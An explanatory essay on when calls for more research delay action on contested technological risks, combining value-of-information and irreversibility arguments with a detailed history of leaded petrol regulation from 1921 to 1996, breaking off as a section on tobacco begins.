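# Does calling for more research delay action on contested technological risks?

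## What a call for more research can do, and when waiting pays

When experts disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, governments often call for more research. American officials did this with leaded petrol in the 1920s, and governments later did the same with cigarettes, chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), acid rain, climate change and genetically modified crops. Many are now doing it with artificial intelligence. Such a call has a *research-first framing* when it presents further study as the step that must come before a decision to restrict or permit the technology.

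Critics regard calls for more research as a way to stall. They argue that the product stays on sale, people remain exposed to it, and the researchers finish by asking for more funding. Defenders warn that a government may instead ban something useful because of an early scare. Both risks are real, so it matters when a call for research slows a decision and when the slower decision is better.

The wording of a call for more research is weak evidence of its purpose, because careful scientists and reluctant ministers use the same words. Such calls are routine in medicine. *Enzyme replacement therapy for Anderson-Fabry disease* cites a survey of 1,016 reviews of medical treatments published by Cochrane, an international network, in which 96% of the reviews recommended further research. Many such recommendations are vague. In another sample of 2,535 Cochrane reviews, cited in *The PRISMA Statement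 for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, a guide to writing such reviews, 82% recommended research on specific treatments, but only 52% suggested which outcomes to measure and 30% what type of patient to study.

Weak evidence also doesn't settle what doctors should do in the meantime. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* covers 852 reviews from 2010 and early 2011. In 58% of them, the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to support or refute the use of some treatment. The reviewers almost always agreed that more study would help, but in just 2.9% of reviews they concluded that doctors should use a treatment only in research until that study was done.

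### Four uses of the same sentence

A call for research can inform a decision, replace one, postpone one, or reopen one that a government has already made.

Research informs a decision when someone with the authority to make it would choose differently depending on the result. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, argued that this requires a well-defined decision, people with the jurisdiction to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive before those people have decided and do not offend strong political interests. She called the hope that commissioned studies would regularly meet these conditions "wildly optimistic". The studies that did change decisions mostly changed small ones. Weiss was writing about social science, and a toxicologist's result may carry more authority than a sociologist's, but her conditions about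 timing, jurisdiction and political interests apply to both.

Research replaces a decision when an organisation commissions a study and does nothing else. Weiss observed that government agencies sometimes use research "to deflect criticism". The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes a symbolic use in which an organisation collects information "with no real intent to take it seriously", in some cases to delay action. This is rewarded because people who commission studies and call in experts show their colleagues and the public that they are behaving as good decision makers do, as Weiss pointed out in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators.

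A government that calls for more research to postpone a decision still intends to make it. This use of the call is the hardest to judge from outside, because the delay may do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on quantities that someone can at least try to estimate.

A call for more research can reopen a question after a government has acted, or after the evidence has become good enough to act on. A new study may show that a restriction was a mistake, and a government that refused to look would leave the mistake in place. An interested party may also ask for new studies to cast doubt on a finding it dislikes. This is one way to produce *manufactured doubt*, which is uncertainty that somebody deliberately creates or exaggerates. Even honest research may fail to settle such a dispute. Sarewitz argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that each side in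 a controversy can draw its own legitimate facts from science, so no amount of technical work will resolve a disagreement over values. Where he is right, a government that waits for research to produce agreement may wait indefinitely.

One call for more research can serve several of these uses at once. A scientist on an advisory panel might support it to get the data, the minister who convened the panel to delay a decision until after an election, and a manufacturer to avoid any rule at all.

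### What is legal while the study runs

Every study takes time, and the rule in force in the meantime, called the *default*, either keeps the technology in use or keeps it off the market. A government that announces "we need more research" has therefore decided to allow the technology for now if it is a petrol additive already on sale, but to block it if it is an unlicensed seed.

An *interim measure* falls between these extremes. It is a limited, reversible rule that applies while research continues, such as a cap on sales or a ban on a single use. A government can also set a *trigger* in advance, which is a finding or date that obliges it to decide or act. If there is no trigger, a study can end without any change in policy.

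The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. It is easy to confuse with the default, and the two often favour the same side. A new medicine normally stays off the market during its trials, and it stays off if the trials settle nothing. But a government could leave a product on sale for three years and order its makers to withdraw it unless they have shown by then that it is safe. The default would then favour the makers, even though the burden of proof was on them. If a product stays in use and the regulator has to prove harm, the manufacturer earns money for as long as the evidence is inconclusive, so it has little reason to pay for a decisive study. If the product stays off the market until its maker proves it safe, the maker wants a quick answer, and the product's opponents and competitors gain if the evidence remains inconclusive.

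A government can err by leaving a real danger unregulated (a *missed hazard*) or by restricting something that turns out to be safe enough (a *false alarm*). False alarms are harder to see, since people who never had a product seldom know what they lost, but the harm they do should be weighed alongside the harm from missed hazards.

### A worked example

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and stays in use, it does $100 million of harm a year. Restricting it costs $20 million a year whether or not it is dangerous, because people lose something useful or pay more for a substitute. The government counts harm and costs over the next twelve years.

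If it must choose now and can't learn more later, leaving the product in use has an average cost of 0.3 × 100 × 12 = 360, while restricting it throughout costs 20 × 12 = 240. It should therefore restrict the product, even though the product is probably safe.

Suppose that a two-year study can settle the question without error, and that the government will afterwards restrict the product only if it is dangerous. If the product stays in use during the study, the expected harm over those two years is 0.3 × 100 × 2 = 60. There is a 0.3 chance that the government restricts the product for the remaining ten years, which adds 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60. The total is 120, half the total for restricting the product for all twelve years. Restricting it during the study lowers the total to 100, because the first two years then add 40 instead of 60.

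The *value of information* is how much people can expect a study's findings to improve the outcome of a decision. Here it is 240 − 100 = 140 with an interim restriction, and 240 − 120 = 120 without one. The government should be willing to pay up to that much for the study.

But a slow study can be worse than restricting the product with no study at all. If the study takes eight years and the product stays in use, the expected harm during the study is 240 and the later restriction adds 24, for a total of 264. The two options break even when the study takes seven years.

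Changing only the probability of danger, to 0.1, reverses the advice. The best choice without a study is then to leave the product alone, at a cost of 120. The two-year study costs 40 with the product in use and 60 with an interim restriction.

| Policy over twelve years | Expected cost if probability of danger is 0.3 | Expected cost if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in use, no study | 360 | 120 |
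| Restrict throughout, no study | 240 | 240 |
| Two-year study, product in use | 120 | 40 |
| Two-year study, interim restriction | 100 | 60 |
| Eight-year study, product in use | 264 | 88 |
| Eight-year study, interim restriction | 184 | 168 |

The bottom row of the table shows that a cautious government can make the same kind of mistake as a careless one. At a probability of 0.1, society loses 168 if the government restricts the product during an eight-year study, more than the 120 it would lose if the government never studied or restricted the product.

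Let *p* be the probability that the product is dangerous, *H* the yearly harm if it is dangerous and in use, *B* the yearly loss from restricting it, and *T* the length of the study in years. Once the study is over, the government does the same thing whichever default it chose, so only the first *T* years differ. Over those years, the expected loss from leaving the product in use exceeds the loss from restricting it by *T*(*pH* − *B*). In the example, this is 2 × (30 − 20) = 20 at a probability of 0.3, and 2 × (10 − 20) = −20 at 0.1. Restriction is therefore the better default only when *p* is above *B*/*H*, which is 0.2 here. A longer study increases the loss from choosing the wrong default but does not change which default is right.

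Real studies are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. Suppose the two-year study gives the right answer eight times in ten, whether the product is dangerous or safe. With an interim restriction in place, the total cost rises from 100 to 176, still well below 240. But a study has value only if some result it could plausibly produce would change the decision, and a study that is right only six times in ten could not change this one. A reassuring result would lower the probability of danger from 0.3 to about 0.22, which is still above the threshold of 0.2, so the government would restrict the product whatever the researchers found.

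The arithmetic also assumes that the government acts on the day the study ends, but resistance may delay it. The British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people know too little about a new technology's effects to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, firms, workers and customers depend on it and resist control. In the example, a two-year study followed by five years of political struggle costs as much as a seven-year study, and the gain from learning is lost. Interim restrictions can also outlast their purpose. At a probability of 0.1, if an interim restriction stays in place for three and a half years after researchers have cleared the product, the whole exercise costs more than doing nothing.

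Collingridge's dilemma is only a tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that wealthy democracies did catch up with many hazards, especially where the technology was new but the pollutant was familiar. Advocates of control often lost the first round or two and won later, as the activity grew and engineers showed that cleaner methods worked. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first," the article observes, and cleaned them up afterwards. By the article's account, this pattern counts as success only if the environment can recover once the controls arrive.

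### Damage that a later decision cannot undo

The example assumes that harm stops when the restriction begins, but much environmental harm continues. Two 1974 papers worked out what follows from this. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can in important cases reduce an activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy would restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

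The reasoning is easiest to follow in the two-period version from Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A government can develop a tract of land now, or leave it and decide later. Development is permanent. In this example, which uses invented numbers, developing now brings an immediate gain of 10. The later value of development is equally likely to be +50 or −40, and everyone will know which by the second period.

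A planner who works with averages puts the later value at 5. Developing now is then worth 10 + 5 = 15 and leaving the land until later is worth 5, so the planner develops. But a planner who waits will develop only if the news is good, which makes waiting worth half of 50, or 25. That is 10 more than developing now, and 20 more than the averaging planner thought waiting was worth. Economists call this difference of 20 the *quasi-option value*. In general, it is the expected value of the best later choice, made with the new information, minus the value of whichever later choice looks best on average today. It can never be negative, because a person can always ignore the new information.

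An irreversible act can still be the better choice. If the immediate gain were 30 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 35 and waiting would be worth 25. Arrow and Fisher made the same point when they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that the decision maker then weighs those benefits against the costs in the usual way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quoted this passage against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

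The argument also depends on someone learning during the delay. According to Fisher, an option to postpone has value only because the decision maker will find something out by waiting. If nobody funds the study, or nobody could do it, the government can still choose later, but it will know no more than it does now.

The case for waiting also depends on how the learning happens. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished *independent learning*, in which researchers can investigate the question without going ahead, from *dependent learning*, in which only going ahead produces the information. Botanists can test the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company cannot find out whether a formation off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil without drilling. With dependent learning, the case for some development becomes stronger, and a strict default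 against use can prevent the research that the government says it is waiting for. But if a few exploratory wells or a small supervised trial would answer the question, this argument supports only the wells or the trial, not general release. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common than dependent learning when the uncertainty is about environmental damage.

Irreversibility is also a less precise idea than the mathematics suggests. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, noted that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. The term is useful only for damage that is large and lasts well beyond the act that caused it.

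### Money sunk in controls

A factory that installs equipment to meet a rule cannot get its money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. The argument for protecting the forest therefore also applies to delaying this spending. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described this tension for pollutants that accumulate. While it is still learning, a society may want to emit less in case the damage is permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted.

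Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both the sunk costs of a policy and the "sunk benefits" of preventing permanent damage by acting early. Ignoring the sunk costs biases the analysis towards adopting the policy at once, while ignoring the sunk benefits biases it against doing so.

In his models, greater uncertainty always led to greater delay. In one numerical example, where the pollutant never decays and there is no uncertainty, the government should act regardless of how much pollution has accumulated. With moderate uncertainty, it should wait until the accumulated pollution passes 6.74 million tons, and with four times that uncertainty, until it passes 16.21 million. More permanent damage favored acting sooner. If the pollutant decayed by 2% a year, the threshold under moderate uncertainty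 rose to 13.05 million tons, because natural decay would undo part of any mistake.

Pindyck's result depends on his assumption that adopting a policy commits society to its entire future cost, whereas waiting another month adds only that month's emissions. He thought such commitments were common in environmental law, but conceded that treating every cost of a policy as sunk "may be extreme". Other models give different answers. Saphores and Carr analysed investment to reduce a pollutant that also accumulates. They found that uncertainty had no simple effect when it was small, but concluded that society should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty was large enough. Theory alone cannot settle whether uncertainty favours waiting, because that depends on which commitments are harder to reverse in each case.

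Both considerations can be added to the worked example. Let *D* be the lasting damage, beyond the yearly harm, that a dangerous product does if it stays in use during the study. Let *K* be the one-off cost of imposing the restriction, such as scrapping a production line. If the product is dangerous, society pays *K* sooner or later anyway, so an interim restriction wastes it only when the product is safe. An interim restriction is therefore worthwhile if *T*(*pH* − *B*) + *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*. At a probability of 0.3 and with no lasting damage, a one-off cost above about 29 cancels the advantage of restricting during a two-year study. At a probability of 0.1 and with no one-off cost, lasting damage above 200 justifies a restriction that otherwise would not be worthwhile. The design of an interim measure therefore matters a great deal. A cap on new sales that officials can lift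 quickly has a small *K*, so most of Pindyck's case for waiting does not apply to it.

### Why delay is hard to attribute

Suppose that a government calls for a study and a binding rule follows fifteen years later. The gap doesn't show how much the call delayed the rule, if at all, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The rule might have come at once, after the same fifteen years, or never, because the finding that persuaded the legislature would not have existed.

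Calls for research also tend to come in the difficult cases. A government can act without further study when a hazard is obvious and a substitute is cheap. It commissions studies when the science is unclear, the industry is powerful or the alternatives are expensive, and each of these conditions slows regulation on its own. Long delays and calls for research would therefore appear together even if the calls had no effect.

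Decisions are rarely made by one person whose mind a study could change. Weiss described officials in many offices taking small steps that rule out some options and narrow others, until a course of action emerges that people recognise as a decision only in retrospect. She reported that a single study seldom redirected the programme it examined, but that ideas from research spread through a policy community and changed what its members took for granted. A study may therefore speed up a rule even if the rule's sponsors never connect the two.

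Motives are no easier to establish. The National Research Council noted that outsiders cannot know what people are thinking when they use research, and that the users themselves probably could not draw sharp distinctions about how they use it. Internal documents sometimes reveal the motive, as when a company writes that it is funding studies to gain time. Even then, the call for research may delay nothing, because the rule may never have had the votes to pass. A sincere call may also delay action, even holding up for a decade a rule that was ready to pass.

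Careful comparison can narrow the uncertainty about whether a call for research caused delay. Useful evidence includes whether a specific proposal was under consideration when the call came, whether its opponents cited the pending study as their reason to wait, and what governments elsewhere did with the same science. Four dates make the cases easier to compare: the first credible warning, the official call for study, the first binding rule, and the main control, meaning the measure that removed most of the exposure or emissions. A call for research cannot have caused the delay that came before it. It could have caused delay between the call and the first binding rule, so rival explanations need checking for that period. A long gap between the first rule and the main control points more often to cost, technology or politics, since by then a government has already accepted that there is something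 to regulate. For a product kept off the market by default, the decision to allow it replaces the main control, and years lost to a false alarm count in the same way as years lost to a missed hazard.

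## Leaded petrol: the 1925 inquiry and the studies that were never funded

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped petrol engines from knocking. Knock, the noise an engine makes when its fuel burns too abruptly under pressure, kept manufacturers from selling higher-compression engines, which got more work out of each gallon. Other additives also stopped knock, but lead was cheap. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. The fuel went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon set up a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation, to market it as "ethyl gasoline", a name that did not mention lead.

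Physicians had long known that lead was a poison, and the first credible warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'*, traced the response through government archives. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they would take "perhaps a year" and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, then asked the chemical firm DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

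The workers who made the additive were the first to die. In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead works in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Counts of the deaths at the three sites range from 11, cited by a labour delegate in 1925, to at least 19, in Kovarik's account. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years.

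General Motors was already paying the US Bureau of Mines for a study that exposed animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. The terms became more restrictive as the work went on, and by August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had won the right to approve any paper before publication. The Bureau released its preliminary findings just after the fifth Bayway death and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

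### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl Corporation stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, convened a conference in Washington on 20 May. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records a day of argument about what to do with a product that nobody had shown to be safe or dangerous in ordinary use. Cumming opened by explaining that no federal law allowed his service to restrict the fuel; only states and cities could do that.

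Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to investigate the poisonings, said on the industry's behalf that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, the sale of leaded petrol "will be discontinued from that moment". He added that such a useful material should not be thrown out on the basis of opinions. The historian Alan Loeb later named this position the Kehoe rule. M. deM. Touart, a hospital director who had seen 39 patients with signs of poisoning by the additive, put the burden of proof on the companies instead. He said the fuel was under suspicion and they should withhold it "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous".

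Each man put the burden of proof on the other side, and each set a standard that nobody could meet soon. Conclusive proof of safety is impossible for any substance. Proof of harm would take many years, because lead accumulates in the body and, as Hamilton told the conference, seldom produces striking symptoms. In practice, the outcome would depend on what was allowed in the absence of proof. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that Kehoe's position protected the company either way. If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the harm during the long wait for proof.

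The critics had evidence for their concern. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, argued from a century of experience with lead dust that a hazard plainly existed and only its size was in doubt. But many of the public health officials present wanted evidence of injury before they would support a ban. Henry Vaughan, the Detroit health commissioner, saw nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify one. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and said the companies could not abandon it because of fears.

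Under a draft resolution, a committee would study the hazard and sales would stop until it reported. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene objected that the committee would have nobody to examine if nobody used the fuel, which is the problem of dependent learning. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, and Haven Emerson, who had helped draft the resolution, replied that the committee could supply a limited number of garages without reopening general sale. Howard objected to any order to stop, and the final text only endorsed the company's suspension as wise. It also called for a report by 1 January if possible, and for full public funding of the study.

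### What the committee measured

Cumming appointed seven scientists, including Edsall, and James Leake of the U.S. Public Health Service ran the study. Leake found his subjects in Dayton and Cincinnati, where drivers had used leaded petrol longest and some customers still had stocks of the additive. The Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains that, with a report due by January, Leake could learn more from people with long exposure than from new subjects he could follow for only a few months.

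He examined 252 men in five groups. Two groups drove cars for much of the working day, one on leaded petrol and one on ordinary petrol. Two more worked in garages and filling stations or delivered fuel, again divided by the type of petrol. He included a fifth group, who worked in factories with heavy lead dust, to check whether the tests could detect lead absorption. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other examiners and the laboratory staff knew only the number, so their expectations could not affect the results. The median exposure to leaded petrol was about two years.

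The physicians looked for ordinary symptoms of lead poisoning and tested the strength of the men's forearm muscles, which lead can weaken. They learned almost nothing from the strength test and more from two laboratory measures: the amount of lead in the men's faeces, and the number of red blood cells with stippling, dark specks that can indicate lead absorption. The figures below come from the Surgeon General's committee (1926).

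| Group | Men | More than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces | Definite stippling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 35% | 12% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 34% | 12% |
| Garage and fuel workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 47% | 24% |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 71% | 46% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 98% | 93% |

The two groups of drivers were practically identical, but garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed more lead than those who handled ordinary petrol. Within the leaded group, the more heavily exposed half excreted more lead than the rest. The committee thought the fuel was the probable cause. With only 21 men in the comparison group, the difference in stippling falls just short of the usual modern threshold for statistical significance, but the stippling and excretion results pointed the same way. None of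 the men who used leaded petrol showed clear symptoms of poisoning, while some of the factory workers did.

The study was careful for one designed and finished in about six months. Its blinding and its factory group were safeguards against a false result. But it could show only whether adult men who were well enough to work developed recognisable lead poisoning within about two years.

Leake's study could not detect slow harm. Edsall had told the conference that for every worker with obvious lead poisoning, many more have vague ill health that physicians overlook, and that people can carry lead for long periods without symptoms. The study could not detect harm to children either, because Leake examined no children and nobody measured learning or intelligence. The two groups of drivers also worked in the same city and breathed some of the same exhaust, so comparing them showed the effect of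 the fuel in a man's own car, not of lead in the air. The committee noticed that men with no known exposure had lead in their bodies, but could not say where it came from.

The committee also studied leaded petrol at too small a scale. Americans used about 700,000 pounds of tetraethyl lead in 1924 and 510 million pounds in 1956. One committee member estimated the effect of street traffic from a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik reports that independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in the air than the test implied.

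In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its use. It warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those in Dayton, and that even the slight storage of lead it had measured might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for the money to continue.

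### Who paid for the research

A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926 and called for the Public Health Service to receive the necessary funds. The service drafted model regulations for the states. No state adopted them, but the Ethyl Corporation agreed to follow them. Sales resumed in June. Newspapers and journals reported that the committee had found the fuel safe.

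Nriagu writes that the Public Health Service declined to pay for further studies and took Kehoe's advice instead. Kehoe had argued that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the research should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the service's supervision.

Once its fuel was back on sale, the company no longer had a reason to want a quick answer. The committee also set no date for a second review and no level of lead in air or blood at which the states should act. So the call for research, which had originally come with a deadline and an interim measure, no longer had either.

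Kehoe led most of the research that followed. He directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry had built and equipped, and he was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the industry paid the rest of his salary. He wrote that his laboratory was at the time the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that industry supplied virtually all the money for American lead research for fifty years. Needleman was hardly neutral, having spent much of his career in dispute with the industry's scientists, but Kehoe told the US Senate much the same in 1966. Cigarette makers later funded research too, but never as large a share of the research in their field.

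Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, and that lead did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To support the claim that lead was natural, he compared exposed workers with people he took to be unexposed, at first other workers in the Dayton plant. When critics said that these workers had also absorbed lead, he went to a remote Mexican village and found lead there as well. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, and this hidden exposure made the exposed workers' lead levels look normal by comparison.

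This mistake may have been honest. Lead was so common that it contaminated samples in almost every laboratory, and a government team in the 1930s might have made the same error. But the monopoly made it unlikely that anybody else would catch it. According to Kovarik, in 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research funds and threatened to sue when he refused, and he did not continue the work.

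The industry did deal with the hazard that had caused the scandal. By 1959 the Public Health Service knew of no case of lead poisoning from making, blending or using leaded petrol since the 1926 rules, apart from illness and deaths among men who cleaned storage tanks. Unlike the factory deaths, which threatened the business, slow damage to the public was not visible and cost the companies little.

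### The 1959 decision

In 1958 the Ethyl Corporation asked the Surgeon General to approve raising the maximum dose of tetraethyl lead from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. The government still had no legal power over the amount, but the Surgeon General appointed a new committee, which met for two days in January 1959.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926. The committee members wrote that they could have made a more objective decision if they had measurements of lead in people's bodies going back to that year. Without those measurements, they could not reach a conclusive answer, and some authorities believed that Americans were already close to the limit of tolerable lead absorption.

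They accepted the increase anyway, reasoning that the available data did not indicate a significantly greater hazard. Their conditions were that the average lead content of American petrol should rise by no more than 0.25 cubic centimetres in any year, that the industry should report its sales, and that the government and manufacturers should jointly study lead in city air and in people. The 1926 committee had been reviewing a product whose sale was suspended, but in 1959 the same lack of evidence counted in favour of adding more lead to a fuel already used in nearly every car.

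### What ended the arrangement

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to date the earth, he found that lead from the laboratory air, the water and even his own hair contaminated his samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out. In a 1965 paper he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He argued that Kehoe had found lead in the body to be typical and wrongly concluded that it was natural.

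In his 1965 paper, Patterson inferred from the size of the increase that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". The paper did not prove that anyone was ill, and critics could fairly say that he had measured exposure but only guessed at the harm. But his argument removed the main reason for thinking ordinary exposure safe. Kehoe reviewed the manuscript and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966, the Surgeon General warned that low doses might injure children and pregnant women. Kehoe told the senators he was certain that such doses were harmless, though he doubted that many people would be as certain.

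Congress then passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required cars to emit 90% less of three other pollutants: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors favoured the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that uses platinum to break these gases down, but lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962 and now had a reason to want leaded petrol withdrawn. New cars with converters became common from 1975, as did pumps with unleaded fuel for them.

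The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners in 1973 to cut the average lead content of their petrol to protect health, in stages from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and in 1974 a panel of federal appeal judges struck down the rule as arbitrary. The full court restored it in March 1976 by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*.

The court had to decide how much certainty the law required. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive that would "endanger" public health, and the company argued that this required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that people are in danger before they are hurt, and that an agency that had to wait for certainty could never prevent damage, only react to it. Danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a smaller chance of grave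 harm can justify a rule. The agency could base its conclusion on many studies, none of them decisive alone, as long as it gave reasons and did not simply guess. This was nearly the reverse of Kehoe's rule. David Schoenbrod, a lawyer with an environmental group, told Kovarik that none of the attorneys in the litigation knew about the dispute of the 1920s.

Stronger evidence of harm came after the court ruling. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, measured lead in milk teeth, which record years of exposure, whereas a blood test shows only recent exposure. According to Kovarik, 2,500 schoolchildren gave teeth. The results, published in 1979, showed that the children with the most lead scored about four IQ points lower than those with the least, after adjustment for social background and other factors. Their teachers also rated their classroom behaviour as worse. None of the children had been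 diagnosed with lead poisoning. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. Two official inquiries followed, and Kovarik reports that both upheld the work.

A national health survey showed that average blood lead in Americans dropped by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead used in petrol. Researchers could detect this link only because the use of lead in petrol had begun to fall. The finding undercut the claim that most of the lead in people's blood came from food and water. In 1982 the EPA considered loosening its limits on lead in petrol as part of a drive for deregulation, but tightened them instead.

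In 1985 the agency's economists estimated that removing nearly all the remaining lead would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986. The benefits would be about three times the cost, counting only children's health, lower car maintenance, better fuel economy and lower emissions of other pollutants. If the newer evidence that lead raises adults' blood pressure was right, the benefits would be more than twelve times the cost. The limit for leaded petrol fell from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Leaded fuel for road vehicles was banned in 1996, by which time it had almost disappeared from sale. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

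### New evidence or new converters

A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of the switch to unleaded petrol from that of the health limits. By 1985, 60% of the petrol sold in the United States was unleaded, mainly because cars with converters needed it. If the other 40% had kept its 1973 lead content of 2.2 grams per gallon, the average across all petrol would have been about 0.9 grams. The health limits then in force lowered the average to about 0.4 grams, and the 1986 limit lowered it to 0.04. So the switch to unleaded petrol had removed more than half of the lead before the strongest health evidence had much effect on policy.

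As cars with catalytic converters replaced older ones, most of the remaining lead in petrol would probably have disappeared by the late 1990s. The health evidence brought that forward by perhaps a decade, during which tens of millions of American children were born. Average blood lead in children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Converters also helped bring about the health limits, because refiners had already learned to make large volumes of unleaded petrol. This lowered the cost of a strict rule and weakened the argument that cars could not run without lead.

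The official call for research came in 1925 and the first binding national rule in 1973, but the call was not responsible for the whole 48-year delay. Federal officials had no power to ban the fuel in 1925, and many of the experts at the conference would have opposed a ban. Without the inquiry, the city and state bans might have spread, or they might have collapsed under pressure from oil and car companies. The inquiry also kept the fuel off the market for a year. The damage came afterwards, when a provisional finding put the fuel back on sale and only its makers paid to check whether the finding still held. Publicly funded research might not have revealed the harm to children by 1940, because the methods were poor, but it would at least have given the 1959 committee its baseline and provided an independent check on Kehoe's results.

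McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The figure is uncertain, partly because national blood surveys began only in 1976 and the researchers had to infer older people's exposure from past petrol use. The total also includes the effects of lead from paint, pipes and food cans, and it relies on studies that adjust imperfectly for poverty. It does not estimate how much of the harm an earlier decision would have prevented.

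An early restriction would also have had drawbacks. Howard told the 1925 conference that the additive could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further. But drivers in Baltimore already used petrol blended with benzol, a coal product that, like the additive, prevented knock and was toxic, and two dozen countries used alcohol blends. Kovarik found company letters from the same year in which Howard rated benzol blends as equal or superior to ethyl gasoline. It is less clear whether refiners could have supplied such fuels to the whole country at a reasonable price. The conference did not cover this question. According to the *New York World*, its organisers decided at the last minute that substitutes were outside its scope.

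## Tobacco: research as a government's answer and as an industry's strategy

Kehoe's laboratory had little competition in research on lead, but by 1950 publicly funded scientists had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The history of tobacco policy is therefore mostly about how governments and companies responded to existing evidence.

### The hospital studies

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected exhaust fumes, tarred roads or tobacco. The Medical Research Council, which funds medical research in Britain with public money, chose the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll to investigate.

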